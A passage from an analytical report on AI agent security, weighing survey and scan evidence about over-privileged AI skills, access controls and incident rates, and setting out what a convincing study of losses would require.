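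Two thirds of the organisations in the Cequence survey didn't enforce least privilege, while *SkillScope* confirmed excessive access in 9.6% of skills. Part of the gap may arise because the survey counted organisations and *SkillScope* counted skills. If an organisation installed ten skills at random, the chance that at least one was over-privileged would be 1 − 0.904¹⁰, or about 64%. Real organisations don't choose skills at random, though, and they can also give a well-designed skill a credential that allows more access than the skill needs.

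Managers' confidence is harder to reconcile with the measurements. The owner of the exposed customer records believed the server was internal, and would presumably have said so in a survey. Even within the IRONSCALES survey, 93% of respondents said their incident response plan covered AI agents, but only 52% had formal policies, controls and response processes all in place. The UK survey suggests that preparation is much rarer among ordinary businesses. It found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those had practices to manage its security risks, or about 7% of all businesses. Some of the other 76% were only considering AI and may have had nothing to secure yet.

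Direct measurements are better evidence of how systems are configured than surveys are, because they don't depend on a manager knowing the answer. But they are weak evidence of losses, since an open server may hold nothing worth stealing.

### Whether controls reduce losses

No known study links use of NIST's framework or its generative AI profile to fewer losses, and none of these scans or surveys establishes that a specific control reduces losses.

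In Teleport's survey of 205 organisations, 76% of those with over-privileged AI systems reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what its task needed. The overall rate was 59%, so if every organisation fell into one of these two groups, about 60 had limited access and about ten of those had an incident. Even with numbers this small, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a large gap.

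The gap could still have other causes. A manager may call an AI system over-privileged only after it has caused trouble. Organisations that use AI heavily may grant more access and have more incidents because they have more agents. Teleport found that the organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of less confident ones, and heavy use might explain that too. The survey result fits the theory behind least privilege. But the survey counted incidents that respondents had experienced or strongly suspected, not money or records lost, so it can't be used to estimate how much the shop would save by narrowing the payment key.

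IBM's widely quoted figures are weaker evidence on this point. According to IBM (2025), 13% of the organisations it studied reported breaches of AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. In the 2026 study, 92% of companies with an AI-related incident lacked such controls, according to Joos's *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (2026). But all 602 organisations in that study had suffered a data breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). As with collections of incident reports, there is no unbreached group for comparison.

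A convincing study would compare similar organisations with and without a control, and take losses from accounts or insurance claims instead of managers' memories. It would also have to be large. If a control halved the 3% annual rate of non-phishing cyber crime among UK businesses, researchers would need about 1,500 businesses with the control and 1,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
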